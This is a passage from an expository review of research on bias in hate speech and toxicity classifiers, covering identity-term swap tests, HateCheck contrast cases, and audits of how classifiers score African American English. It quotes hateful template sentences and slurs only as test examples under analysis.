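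### Dixon's sentence templates

Swapping identity terms in real comments often goes wrong. Replacing "black" with "gay" in a comment about black coffee tests nothing useful, and turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews requires changing "church" as well. Dixon and colleagues avoided these problems by writing their own sentences with a slot for the identity term. Their templates include harmless sentences, such as "I am <IDENTITY>" and "<IDENTITY> people are just like everyone else", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all <IDENTITY>". Filling the slots produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

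Every term appears in the same sentences, so no group's examples are longer, angrier or harder to classify than another's. Such differences are the main difficulty with comparing error rates on real comments. The writer of a template also knows whether it is abusive, so raters don't have to label it. Rare terms such as "bisexual" get as many examples as common ones.

However, few people write comments like these. In "I am gay", the identity term is a third of the sentence, and the classifier has almost no other evidence to use. Real comments usually contain more. On an updated version of the template set, Garg and colleagues measured a gap of 0.180 for harmless sentences, somewhat more than the 0.140 for short real comments. For toxic templates the gap was only 0.061, probably because words like "hate" produce a high score whichever group follows them. A template test can show that a classifier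 relies on a term, but not how many users will lose comments as a result. The 77,000 examples also contain much less variety than a reader might expect, because the same sentences recur for each term.

### Swaps that change the meaning

The main objection to counterfactual tests is that two versions of a sentence may deserve different scores. A classifier may be right to score "That's so gay," a common insult, differently from "That's so straight." Stereotypes cause the same problem, because a sentence that repeats an old slander about one group can be merely odd when it names another. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

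They address this by concentrating on comments that raters labelled non-toxic. They reason that an asymmetric pair usually arises when a sentence is abusive only because of the group it names, with no other sign of toxicity. Replacing that group with most others would make the sentence harmless. The scores should therefore often differ after a swap in a toxic comment, whereas most altered versions of a harmless comment should be harmless too. They also expect stereotypes to appear more often in toxic comments.

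Some of their evidence supports the distinction. They trained a second classifier to give nearly equal scores whichever identity term a comment contained. It missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, and that none of the 20 toxic comments caught only by the second classifier had one. Asymmetric pairs are therefore common enough among toxic comments to distort a test, but they don't explain the other 56 misses.

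Restricting the test to non-toxic comments removes some asymmetric pairs, but not all. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when a swap turns the phrase into "white power". Similarly, "Americans run the banks" is a harmless if doubtful claim, while "Jews run the banks" is an antisemitic one. The restriction also depends on accurate labels. If raters wrongly labelled harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the test would leave out the comments in which reliance on "gay" does the most damage. A test on harmless comments also cannot show whether a classifier misses abuse of some groups more than others. A low average gap on non-toxic comments is still good evidence that a classifier doesn't rely much on the listed terms. When a single pair has a large gap, someone has to read both sentences before calling the gap an error.

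The objection is strongest for implicit hate, where a sentence insults a group without using a slur and often depends on what people already say about that group. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, nevertheless ask for nearly equal scores there. They have a language model score a sentence for several groups and calculate the variance of the scores. If they judge the risk of unfairness high enough, they prompt the model to score the sentence again and keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. In their illustration, scores of 0.88 for Black people and 0.69 for white people become 0.72 and 0.71. The result mainly shows that the model can follow the instruction, since the researchers measure the same equality they told it to produce.

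### A swap test with 125 groups

The same difficulty affects a much larger experiment in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025). It used a factorial design, which combines every option for one part of a sentence with every option for the others. Each hateful sentence contained "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, and most also had an incitement to hostility or violence. This gave 7,668 hateful sentences for each group. With positive and neutral sentences included, the total was more than 1.3 million.

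The study tested seven systems that were current in early 2025. Four were general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the others were OpenAI's moderation service, Mistral's moderation service and Perspective API. Their scores for the same text varied widely. The average score for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 with Mistral's.

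Differences within one system are better evidence of reliance on the group's name. OpenAI's service gave an average score of 0.814 to hateful sentences about Christians, about twice its average for the same sentences about "woke people". This difference could be correct under a definition of hate speech that covers only protected characteristics such as religion. The list of groups also includes Nazis, racists and "stupid people", so many of the swaps change a sentence's meaning.

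All four language models also applied different decision boundaries to different groups. Each model gave a sentence a score from 1 to 10 and a separate verdict on whether to flag it. Fasching and Lelkes rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve for each group to find the score at which the verdict typically changed. For Mistral Large, this was around 0.4 for Christians and around 0.5 for Asians, so a sentence scored at 0.45 would usually be flagged if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. The two moderation services appeared to use fixed cut-offs, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral, so the group could affect their decisions only by changing the score. Perspective API gives no verdict to compare.

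The boundaries for slurs are less certain. Claude and GPT-4o had boundaries near zero for some slurs, meaning that they flagged nearly every sentence containing one. With so few unflagged sentences, these boundaries are hard to locate. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its results for them come from an incomplete sample.

Whether a positive sentence should be flagged can depend on a site's policy. Mistral's moderation service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03, and sites would differ on whether to remove such praise. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with slurs against Black people, Claude's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. The experiment did not include human judgements, so it can't show which scores were closer to what readers think. According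 to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers were still working on that comparison.

### Keeping the word and changing the message

A contrast set reverses the swap test by keeping the identity term or slur and changing the message's purpose so that the correct label changes. A classifier that relies on the word alone will give both versions similar scores.

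Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a widely used English test suite, on this principle. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 kinds of test. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences written as close contrasts to hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" to contrast with "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with other cases from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases.

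They tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson's Twitter data and the other on a larger Twitter dataset by Antigoni Maria Founta and colleagues. They also tested Perspective API in December 2020 and a commercial service called SiftNinja in January 2021. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classified correctly.

| Type of case | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
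|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an attack | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral statement naming a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Hateful statement negated | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

All four classifiers flagged most of the reclaimed slurs but almost never flagged harmless swearing. They had evidently learned that some offensive words have innocent uses, but not that most slurs do. SiftNinja is the clearest example. It caught only 9% of all hateful cases, yet it flagged every reclaimed use of four of the five slurs and accepted every reclaimed use of "bitch", as though it were checking for words on a forbidden list. Each slur had only 15 to 19 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain why SiftNinja got every case wrong for four of them.

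A failed contrast doesn't show which words caused the error. When Perspective API flagged "No Muslim deserves to die", the cause may have been "deserves to die" rather than "Muslim". HateCheck can help separate these explanations because it repeats 421 sentences for seven groups. Perspective API's accuracy on them was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group, so its mistakes seem to have depended much more on the rest of the sentence than on which of the seven groups was named. The BERT model trained on Davidson's data was right only 34.9% of the time for sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. However, all seven groups are frequent targets of abuse, so without sentences about groups such as straight people or Christians, the comparison can't detect a penalty that applies equally to all seven.

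### Current models on the same tests

Newer models do far better on HateCheck, but some of the differences between groups remain. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful cases and accuracy on harmless ones) above 0.95. On the 421 repeated sentences, they then calculated each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the average rate for the other six groups.

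The models Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash reversed their decisions on 10.5% and 0.9% of the hateful sentences, respectively, when only the group changed. Most of the clear differences concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 accepted "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the sentence when it named any other group.

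The models also had to provide explanations for their decisions. For 22 of the 30 sentences that Hy4 missed for women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but its explanation for flagging another group's version cited that group's protected status. Wang and Song don't assume that such explanations reveal how a model reached its decision, but the stated standards do differ for otherwise identical sentences. One could reasonably read either "women like you" or "trans people like you" as an attack on an individual, so that reading doesn't justify the different standards. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap.

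Some groups appeared to have more false positives than others across the whole test suite, but the differences largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared only sentences that exist for all seven groups. The cause was reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups and not others.

Reclaimed slurs are still difficult for systems newer than the four in the original HateCheck study. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the affected communities. None reliably matched the community labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The language models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1,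 which newer versions have since replaced.

### Contrast cases in eleven languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test suite to ten more languages, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Sabadin and colleagues combined it with the English version and found that 51 of 55 combinations of system and language did worse than individual native speakers. They used AUC to measure how often a system scored implicit hate above harmless sentences that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For the keyword list, which produces no score, they used balanced accuracy.

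The keyword list had a balanced accuracy of 0.43 to 0.53, depending on the language, and an ordinary toxicity classifier scored 0.52 to 0.64. Three guard models scored 0.54 to 0.87, and the annotators who had checked the test suites scored 0.70 to 0.99. Two larger guard models did better than a small one in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

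Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. That set a low standard for the guard models, so these exceptions don't show that the models understood French well. The fourth was the guard model PolyGuard in Dutch, at 0.85 compared with 0.90 for the annotators.

The keyword list gives the most direct evidence about identity terms. It caught implicit hate largely because the sentences contained words such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused its false positives. Removing them would reduce both its false positives and its few correct detections. The comparison can't provide similar evidence for the learned systems because the two sets of sentences are not matched pairs and differ in more than whether they are hateful.

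Sabadin and colleagues also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot, and this may have lowered the models' scores. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have been trained on it, which would have raised those systems' scores. The three researchers have a commercial interest in the conclusion because two of them founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third advises it. They have published each system's output for every case, so other researchers can check the figures.

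## Comparing scores for African American English and other English in large collections of posts

Dialect audits start with a model that estimates the dialect of each post, because no list of words can identify every post in AAE. They then compare a classifier's scores for AAE and white-aligned English. The best-known audits use the model by Blodgett and colleagues, so its weaknesses affect their results.

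### How the dialect model works

Nobody trained this model on tweets that linguists had identified as AAE. It learns from where people tweet:

1. Blodgett and colleagues collected public tweets from 2013 that carried coordinates and looked up the census block group for each location, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.
2. For each user, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over all the places the user tweeted from.
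3. The model has a separate set of word frequencies for each of the four groups. It treats every tweet as a mixture of the four sets, and assumes that the mixture tends to resemble the user's neighbourhood.
4. It repeatedly assigns each word of each tweet to one of the groups and updates the frequencies, until they settle.

In the last step, leaving out a small correction for rare words, the chance of assigning a word to a group is proportional to:

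(frequency of the word in the group) × (other words in the tweet assigned to the group + 10 × the group's share of the neighbourhood)

Suppose a word is nine times as frequent in the Black-aligned set as in the white-aligned one. It appears in a tweet with four other words, two assigned to each set, and the user's neighbourhood is 30% Black and 60% white. The word's weight is 9 × (2 + 3) = 45 for the Black-aligned set and 1 × (2 + 6) = 8 for the white-aligned set, where the 3 and 6 come from the neighbourhood shares. Ignoring the other two groups, the word has an 85% chance of being assigned to the Black-aligned set. A tweet's AAE score is the average share of its words that the model assigns to that set. When auditors apply the finished model to tweets without coordinates, it starts from equal shares for all four groups and uses only the words.

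Blodgett and colleagues checked the results against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, all but "brotha", which has passed into general use, were at least as frequent in the Black-aligned set as in the others. Constructions such as "I be tripping" became more common as a tweet's AAE score rose to 0.7 to 0.8, then became rarer at higher scores. The drop may be due to length, since the highest-scoring tenth of tweets averaged 7.1 words, compared with 9.4 overall. Auditors often count a tweet as AAE only if it scores above 0.8, which favours short tweets with distinctive words over those richest in AAE grammar.

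### Dialect and labels in two Twitter datasets

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues applied the model to two datasets often used to train classifiers. Thomas Davidson and colleagues built one by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers judged each tweet, with instructions to consider the context and not just particular words. Antigoni Maria Founta and colleagues built the other from a random sample of tweets, plus others that had a negative tone and contained a Hatebase term. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet.

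The table shows how strongly each label correlates with a tweet's AAE score, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
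| Founta | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

AAE correlates much more strongly with the milder labels, "offensive" and "abusive", than with hate speech. To check whether a single word was responsible, Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations repeatedly, each time leaving out tweets that contained a particular word. Almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they left out tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form that many AAE speakers use without hostility.

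The direction of the difference depends partly on where the posts come from. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) ran the dialect model on a third dataset, HateXplain, which combines posts from Twitter and Gab, a platform known for hosting far-right groups. Annotators had labelled 15.3% of its AAE posts hateful, compared with 35.0% of its white-aligned posts.

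### False positives in the test data

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on the 15% of tweets they had held back. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the network trained on the Davidson data labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned tweets offensive. With the Founta data, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

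Many later papers cite these figures as evidence that classifiers flag harmless AAE, but the figures don't measure that directly, because tweets that annotators labelled hate speech also count as "not offensive". If the network calls one of these tweets offensive, that is a false positive for the "offensive" label, even though a site that removes both hate speech and offensive tweets would have been right to remove it.

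Such tweets make up much of the AAE group. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that 93.2% of AAE tweets in the Davidson data were labelled offensive, 4.0% hateful and only 2.8% neutral. About 59% of the AAE tweets without the "offensive" label were hateful, compared with about 13% of the white-aligned ones. If the network mistook 70% of hateful tweets for merely offensive ones in both groups, that alone would produce false positive rates of 41% and 9%, close to the published figures, even if it never flagged a neutral tweet. The 70% is hypothetical, but this kind of confusion does occur. A BERT model that Maronikolakis and colleagues trained on part of the same data labelled only 1.0% of AAE tweets hateful.

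The sample is also small. At the looser cut-off that Maronikolakis and colleagues used, the held-out data would contain only about 80 AAE tweets without the "offensive" label, so the 46.3% could be off by about ten points in either direction by chance. The gap between 46.3% and 9.0% is much too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how often the network flagged acceptable AAE tweets.

### Scores on ordinary tweets

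Researchers had searched for abusive words to build both datasets, so Sap and colleagues also ran their networks on two collections of everyday tweets. They divided the first, which came from Blodgett and colleagues, by AAE score. The second contained 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people, 374 of them African American, who had stated their race in a survey. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each network assigned to its main label.

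| Network and label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio | Black authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

The ratio is above two when the dialect model defines the groups, but only about 1.5 when users state their own race. One reason is that Black users write many of their tweets in other kinds of English. If a little under half of their tweets were in AAE and the rest scored like white users' tweets, a ratio of 2.1 for dialect would correspond to about 1.5 for race.

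In the survey collection, a tweet's AAE score had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether its author was African American, and so accounts for about 4% of the variation. A result for AAE tweets is therefore not a result for Black users in general. The low correlation doesn't make the model a poor detector of AAE, because many African Americans rarely tweet in it.

Sap and colleagues also obtained toxicity scores from Perspective API in December 2018. The correlation between these scores and AAE was 0.310 in the Davidson data and 0.453 in the Founta data, but only 0.056 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets from the Blodgett collection. A correlation this low can still occur with a large disparity in flag rates, because sites flag few ordinary tweets. If 10% of tweets were in AAE, and a site flagged 3% of those and 1% of the others, AAE tweets would be three times as likely to be flagged, but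 the correlation would be only about 0.055. Sap and colleagues do not report flag rates for Perspective API, so its disparity on ordinary tweets remains unclear.

### Classifiers trained on five datasets

In the same year, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested whether the pattern held for other training data by adding three Twitter datasets. For the first, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither. For the second, Waseem later had feminist and anti-racist activists relabel some of those tweets and label new ones. For the third, Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues had labelled tweets as harassment or not.

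For each dataset, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier that adds up weights for words and short phrases. They then selected tweets from users who averaged at least 80% for one variety across all their tweets, which gave 1.1 million Black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. Selecting by user also includes plainer tweets that a cut-off for individual tweets would leave out. Each classifier labelled 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

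| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets (%) | White-aligned tweets (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
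| Founta | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The researchers expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism and hate speech, since African Americans are often the targets. Only the racism label in the oldest dataset matched that expectation, and that dataset's examples of racism were mostly anti-Muslim.

In the Founta training data, AAE tweets were slightly less likely than others to carry the spam label, yet the classifier applied it to Black-aligned tweets almost twice as often. A learned association between AAE and spam can't easily explain this difference. Perhaps the classifier makes more errors on tweets whose words rarely appeared in the training data.

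### Film reviews and spoken interviews

Almost all of this evidence comes from Twitter, but Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) also used other sources in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. They tested three toxicity classifiers (Perspective API and two versions of Detoxify, an open-source model) and three sentiment tools, which rate how positive or negative a text is. Their four datasets were 500 tweets, the automatic captions of 634 YouTube film reviews, and two sets of interviews, one with African Americans across several regions and one with white residents of central Ohio.

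The researchers measured AAE by counting expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries, rather than relying on the dialect model. The top fifth of tweets without any of these expressions scored at least 0.25 on Perspective API, compared with at least about 0.55 for the top fifth of tweets with one or more. In the tweets, the reviews and the interviews, the number of expressions still predicted higher Perspective API scores after the researchers controlled for parts of speech and for categories of vocabulary such as swearing. Rule-based sentiment tools showed the effect less than the machine-learning models did.

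They also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings where one scored among the highest 2.5% and the other among the lowest. In the interviews, they found 243 such pairs across all the tools. The worse-scoring sentence had more AAE expressions in 187 pairs and fewer in 30. The split was much weaker in the film reviews, at 272 to 209.

The dictionary count is a doubtful measure of dialect, however. Resende and colleagues' totals work out at 1.03 expressions per sentence both for reviewers they took to be Black and for the other reviewers. In the interviews, the figures were 0.96 for African American speakers and 0.97 for white speakers. Many entries are presumably ordinary English words that have an extra meaning in AAE. Longer sentences are also more likely to contain both a dictionary expression and a word that raises the score, and the researchers did not match their pairs for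 length. In the interviews, the speaker's group did not significantly predict the scores once the researchers controlled for the other features. The study shows that certain words are associated with higher scores in speech as well as in tweets, but it is weak evidence that classifiers penalise AAE speakers in interviews.

### A 2025 benchmark and the gap for language models

The most recent comparison, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), applied an older model to 10,000 AAE and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the Blodgett collection. The model, toxic-bert, is a public BERT model trained on comments Jigsaw released for a competition. Its average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for white-aligned English. The average "identity hate" scores were both low, but the AAE score was about nine times as high (0.046 versus 0.005). The median toxicity score for AAE was about 0.05, so a minority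 of high-scoring tweets accounts for most of the gap in average toxicity.

Ghimire also reports higher false positive rates for AAE at every threshold between the extremes. Calling these false positives assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which nobody checked, so the figures only show the share of tweets the model flagged. The AAE sample includes the one-word tweet "Smh" ("shaking my head"), which has an AAE score of 0.90. The model's documentation now recommends a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

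We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares how guard models or general-purpose language models score AAE and white-aligned posts, though one may exist. Sabadin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in October 2026, and the only studies they cited on classifiers and AAE were the two from 2019.

Research on related questions gives some reason for concern. The weakness that Chance and Chang found on three slurs reclaimed in Black communities is one example, though it may not extend to the whole dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that detect emotions in tweets. The best of them wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in tweets with many AAE features. One model's false positive rate rose from 25% on tweets with few such features to 60% on tweets with many.

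Two studies tested language models on AAE generated by software. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used grammatical rules to convert English statements into several dialects. Two small models agreed with human toxicity ratings about four percentage points less often on the AAE versions, but this does not show whether the models scored AAE too high or too low. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite 3,000 posts. The AAE versions changed the hate speech verdicts of four models in 8.5% to 20.0% of cases. For three of the four, British English versions changed more verdicts, so the models were not reacting to AAE in particular. The rewriting also produced caricatures, adding phrases such as "fo sho" and "ya hear me?" that had no basis in the original posts.

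### How much unequal rates of abuse could explain

A difference in flag rates on unlabelled tweets shows bias only if the groups break the rules equally often. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and note that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

The assumption matters because a classifier with identical error rates for two groups can still flag one more often. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable posts. In a group where 10% of posts break the rules, it flags 18% of all posts, 9% correctly and 9% wrongly. In a group where 20% break the rules, it flags 26%, 18% correctly and 8% wrongly. It therefore flags the second group's posts 1.4 times as often, nearly as high as the ratio between Black and white authors in the survey collection.

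The same arithmetic sets a limit on this explanation. If the error rates are equal:

gap in flag rates = (detection rate − false positive rate) × gap in violation rates

The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so the gap in violations must be at least as large as the gap in flags. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the Davidson data labelled 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive. For its error rates to be equal for both groups, abuse would have to be at least 13.8 percentage points more common in the Black-aligned tweets. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. If at most 3% of each group's tweets are abusive, the classifier's false positive rate was at least 19% for Black-aligned tweets and at most 9% for white-aligned ones.

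If the rule covers only real abuse, the objection therefore does not explain the large gaps. These are the gaps for the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta data when dialect defines the groups, and the 13-point gap between toxic-bert's average scores. A slight difference in behaviour could produce the 0.9-point gap for the Golbeck data, so the objection holds there. The comparisons by stated race fall in between, with gaps of 6.5 points for the Davidson network and 3.4 points for the Founta network.

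None of the gaps is firm evidence of classifier error if the rule covers offensive words regardless of meaning, as the "offensive" label in the Davidson data does. Two groups could easily differ by 14 points in their use of such words. The extra flags would then be correct under that rule, and any objection would be to the rule itself.

### When the same words mark dialect and abuse

A second objection is that the dialect model identifies AAE by its words, and a classifier identifies abuse largely the same way. If some words raise both scores, selecting tweets with high AAE scores also selects tweets that the classifier will flag. For example, an AAE speaker might write ten tweets, two of them with a distinctive swear word. If only those two pass the AAE cut-off, the speaker's dialect will look far more offensive than it is. Davidson and colleagues concede that this may have contributed to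 their results.

They tested part of the problem by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word with a final "a" appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. They conclude that the disparities mostly persist among these tweets but are generally smaller. For the Davidson and Founta data, however, the remaining differences are in which label a tweet receives. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the Davidson classifier labelled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets hateful and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of white-aligned ones. It gave more than 99% of each group's tweets one of these two labels, so a site that removed both kinds would treat the groups nearly alike when their tweets contained the word. A clearer disparity remained for the sexism label, which the two Waseem classifiers applied about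 1.5 times as often to Black-aligned tweets with the n-word variant as to white-aligned ones.

Even if the Davidson classifier flagged every tweet containing either of these two words, they would account for at most 3.3 points of the 13.8-point gap on ordinary tweets, or about a quarter. Other words could account for much of the rest. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the words of 75,023 tweets from the Founta data into 30 topics. Two of the topics were especially common in tweets labelled abusive or hateful. One consisted of casual cursing and rose steeply with the AAE score. In abusive tweets with an AAE score of about 0.8, it made up more than half of the text. The other contained personal attacks and pornography, and became rarer as the AAE score rose. Casual cursing therefore accounts for most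 of the link between AAE and abuse in this dataset, and the researchers were not sure that the typical tweets in that topic were meant to be abusive.

The comparison by stated race avoids this second objection, because users' answers about their race do not depend on the words in their tweets. The ratio of about 1.5 is therefore better evidence of a disparity between Black and white users than the larger ratios for dialect. But it does not show whether AAE grammar and spelling, swearing, or the tweets' topics raised the scores.

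## Rewriting African American English to find which features raise the score

An experimenter can try to separate the effects of AAE grammar, spelling and swearing by rewriting a message and scoring both versions. This resembles swapping an identity term, except that the experimenter has to choose which features to change and check that the meaning stays the same.

### Paired phrases

Sap and colleagues illustrated the problem with two pairs of phrases from a 1998 chapter by the linguist Arthur Spears. Spears reported that AAE speakers understand the AAE versions as harmless. At the time, Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. It scored "What's up, bro!" at 7%, and an AAE equivalent with "Wussup" and the n-word ending in "a" at 90%.

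Both AAE versions contain a word that many other English speakers consider a swear word or a slur. In the first pair, replacing "him" with "his ass" is the only change, so the 89-point difference shows that the classifier relied on that expression. The difference does not show how the classifier would score AAE without such words.

Resende and colleagues give a pair of sentences without profanity. Perspective API scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, and the score from one version of Detoxify rose from 0.03 to 0.76. But "fuhgit" starts like a common swear word, and a classifier might treat it as a disguised spelling of that word. Scoring an equally odd misspelling unrelated to AAE would help show whether the dialect raised the scores.

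### Replacing the swear words in 6,000 tweets

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of profanity on a larger scale. They trained one BERT classifier on 24,783 tweets from the Davidson data and another on 50,487 from the Founta data. They applied both to 50,000 tweets that the Blodgett dialect model had given an AAE score of at least 0.9. They then replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning, which was possible for about 6,000 tweets.

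The table shows the percentage of tweets that received each label. The "either" rows are sums, since each tweet gets only one label.

| Classifier and label | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 28.5 | 96.2 | 64.1 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Davidson, either | 29.4 | 98.6 | 66.0 |
| Founta, abusive | 19.9 | 67.8 | 51.0 |
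| Founta, hateful | 5.4 | 27.9 | 5.5 |
| Founta, either | 25.3 | 95.7 | 56.5 |

Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30%. That range is close to the falls for three of the labels (17, 22 and 32 percentage points), but it understates the effect on a site that removes both kinds of tweet. With the Founta classifier, such a site would have removed 95.7% of the tweets before rewording and 56.5% after it, a fall of 39 points.

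The effect on the whole collection is much smaller, because the reworded tweets make up only about 12% of it. Rewording them would lower the Davidson classifier's overall flag rate from 29.4% to about 25%. Some of the other flagged tweets probably contain swear words that the method missed or could not replace.

Both classifiers still flagged more than half of the reworded tweets. Leftover profanity explains some of these flags. In a manual check of 50 tweets, 78% of the rewordings removed every swear word and kept the meaning. But the Davidson classifier labelled the reworded tweet "Nah you my man bruh" offensive and the Founta classifier labelled it abusive, although it contains no profanity. Rewording also led to a harsher label for 166 tweets with the Davidson classifier and 362 with the Founta classifier.

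Harris and colleagues reworded only AAE tweets, which is the main gap in the design. Removing swear words would presumably lower the scores of white-aligned tweets too, so the experiment shows that the classifiers relied on profanity, but not how much of the difference between the dialects profanity explains. Resende and colleagues came closer to answering that question by repeating their analysis without any sentence that contained one of 363 swear words. The results did not change significantly. Their regression also linked AAE expressions to higher Perspective API scores after controlling for swearing, although swearing had the larger coefficient for tweets (0.86, compared with 0.22 for AAE expressions, with both counts scaled from 0 to 1).

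### The choice of replacement words

Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the profanity experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. Harris and colleagues had not published their code, so Bose and colleagues followed the written description and built their own list of replacements. Both kinds of classifier again flagged tweets less often after rewording, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the list, and the researchers could not recreate a list comparable to the original.

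The method for finding replacements may explain this sensitivity. Harris and colleagues used word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. The nearest match for a swear word can easily be another swear word or a mild insult, and a replacement list that includes such matches will reduce the flags less than one limited to neutral words. The direction of the result is therefore well supported, but the exact percentages apply only to the replacement list used.

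### Does grammar matter without the swearing?

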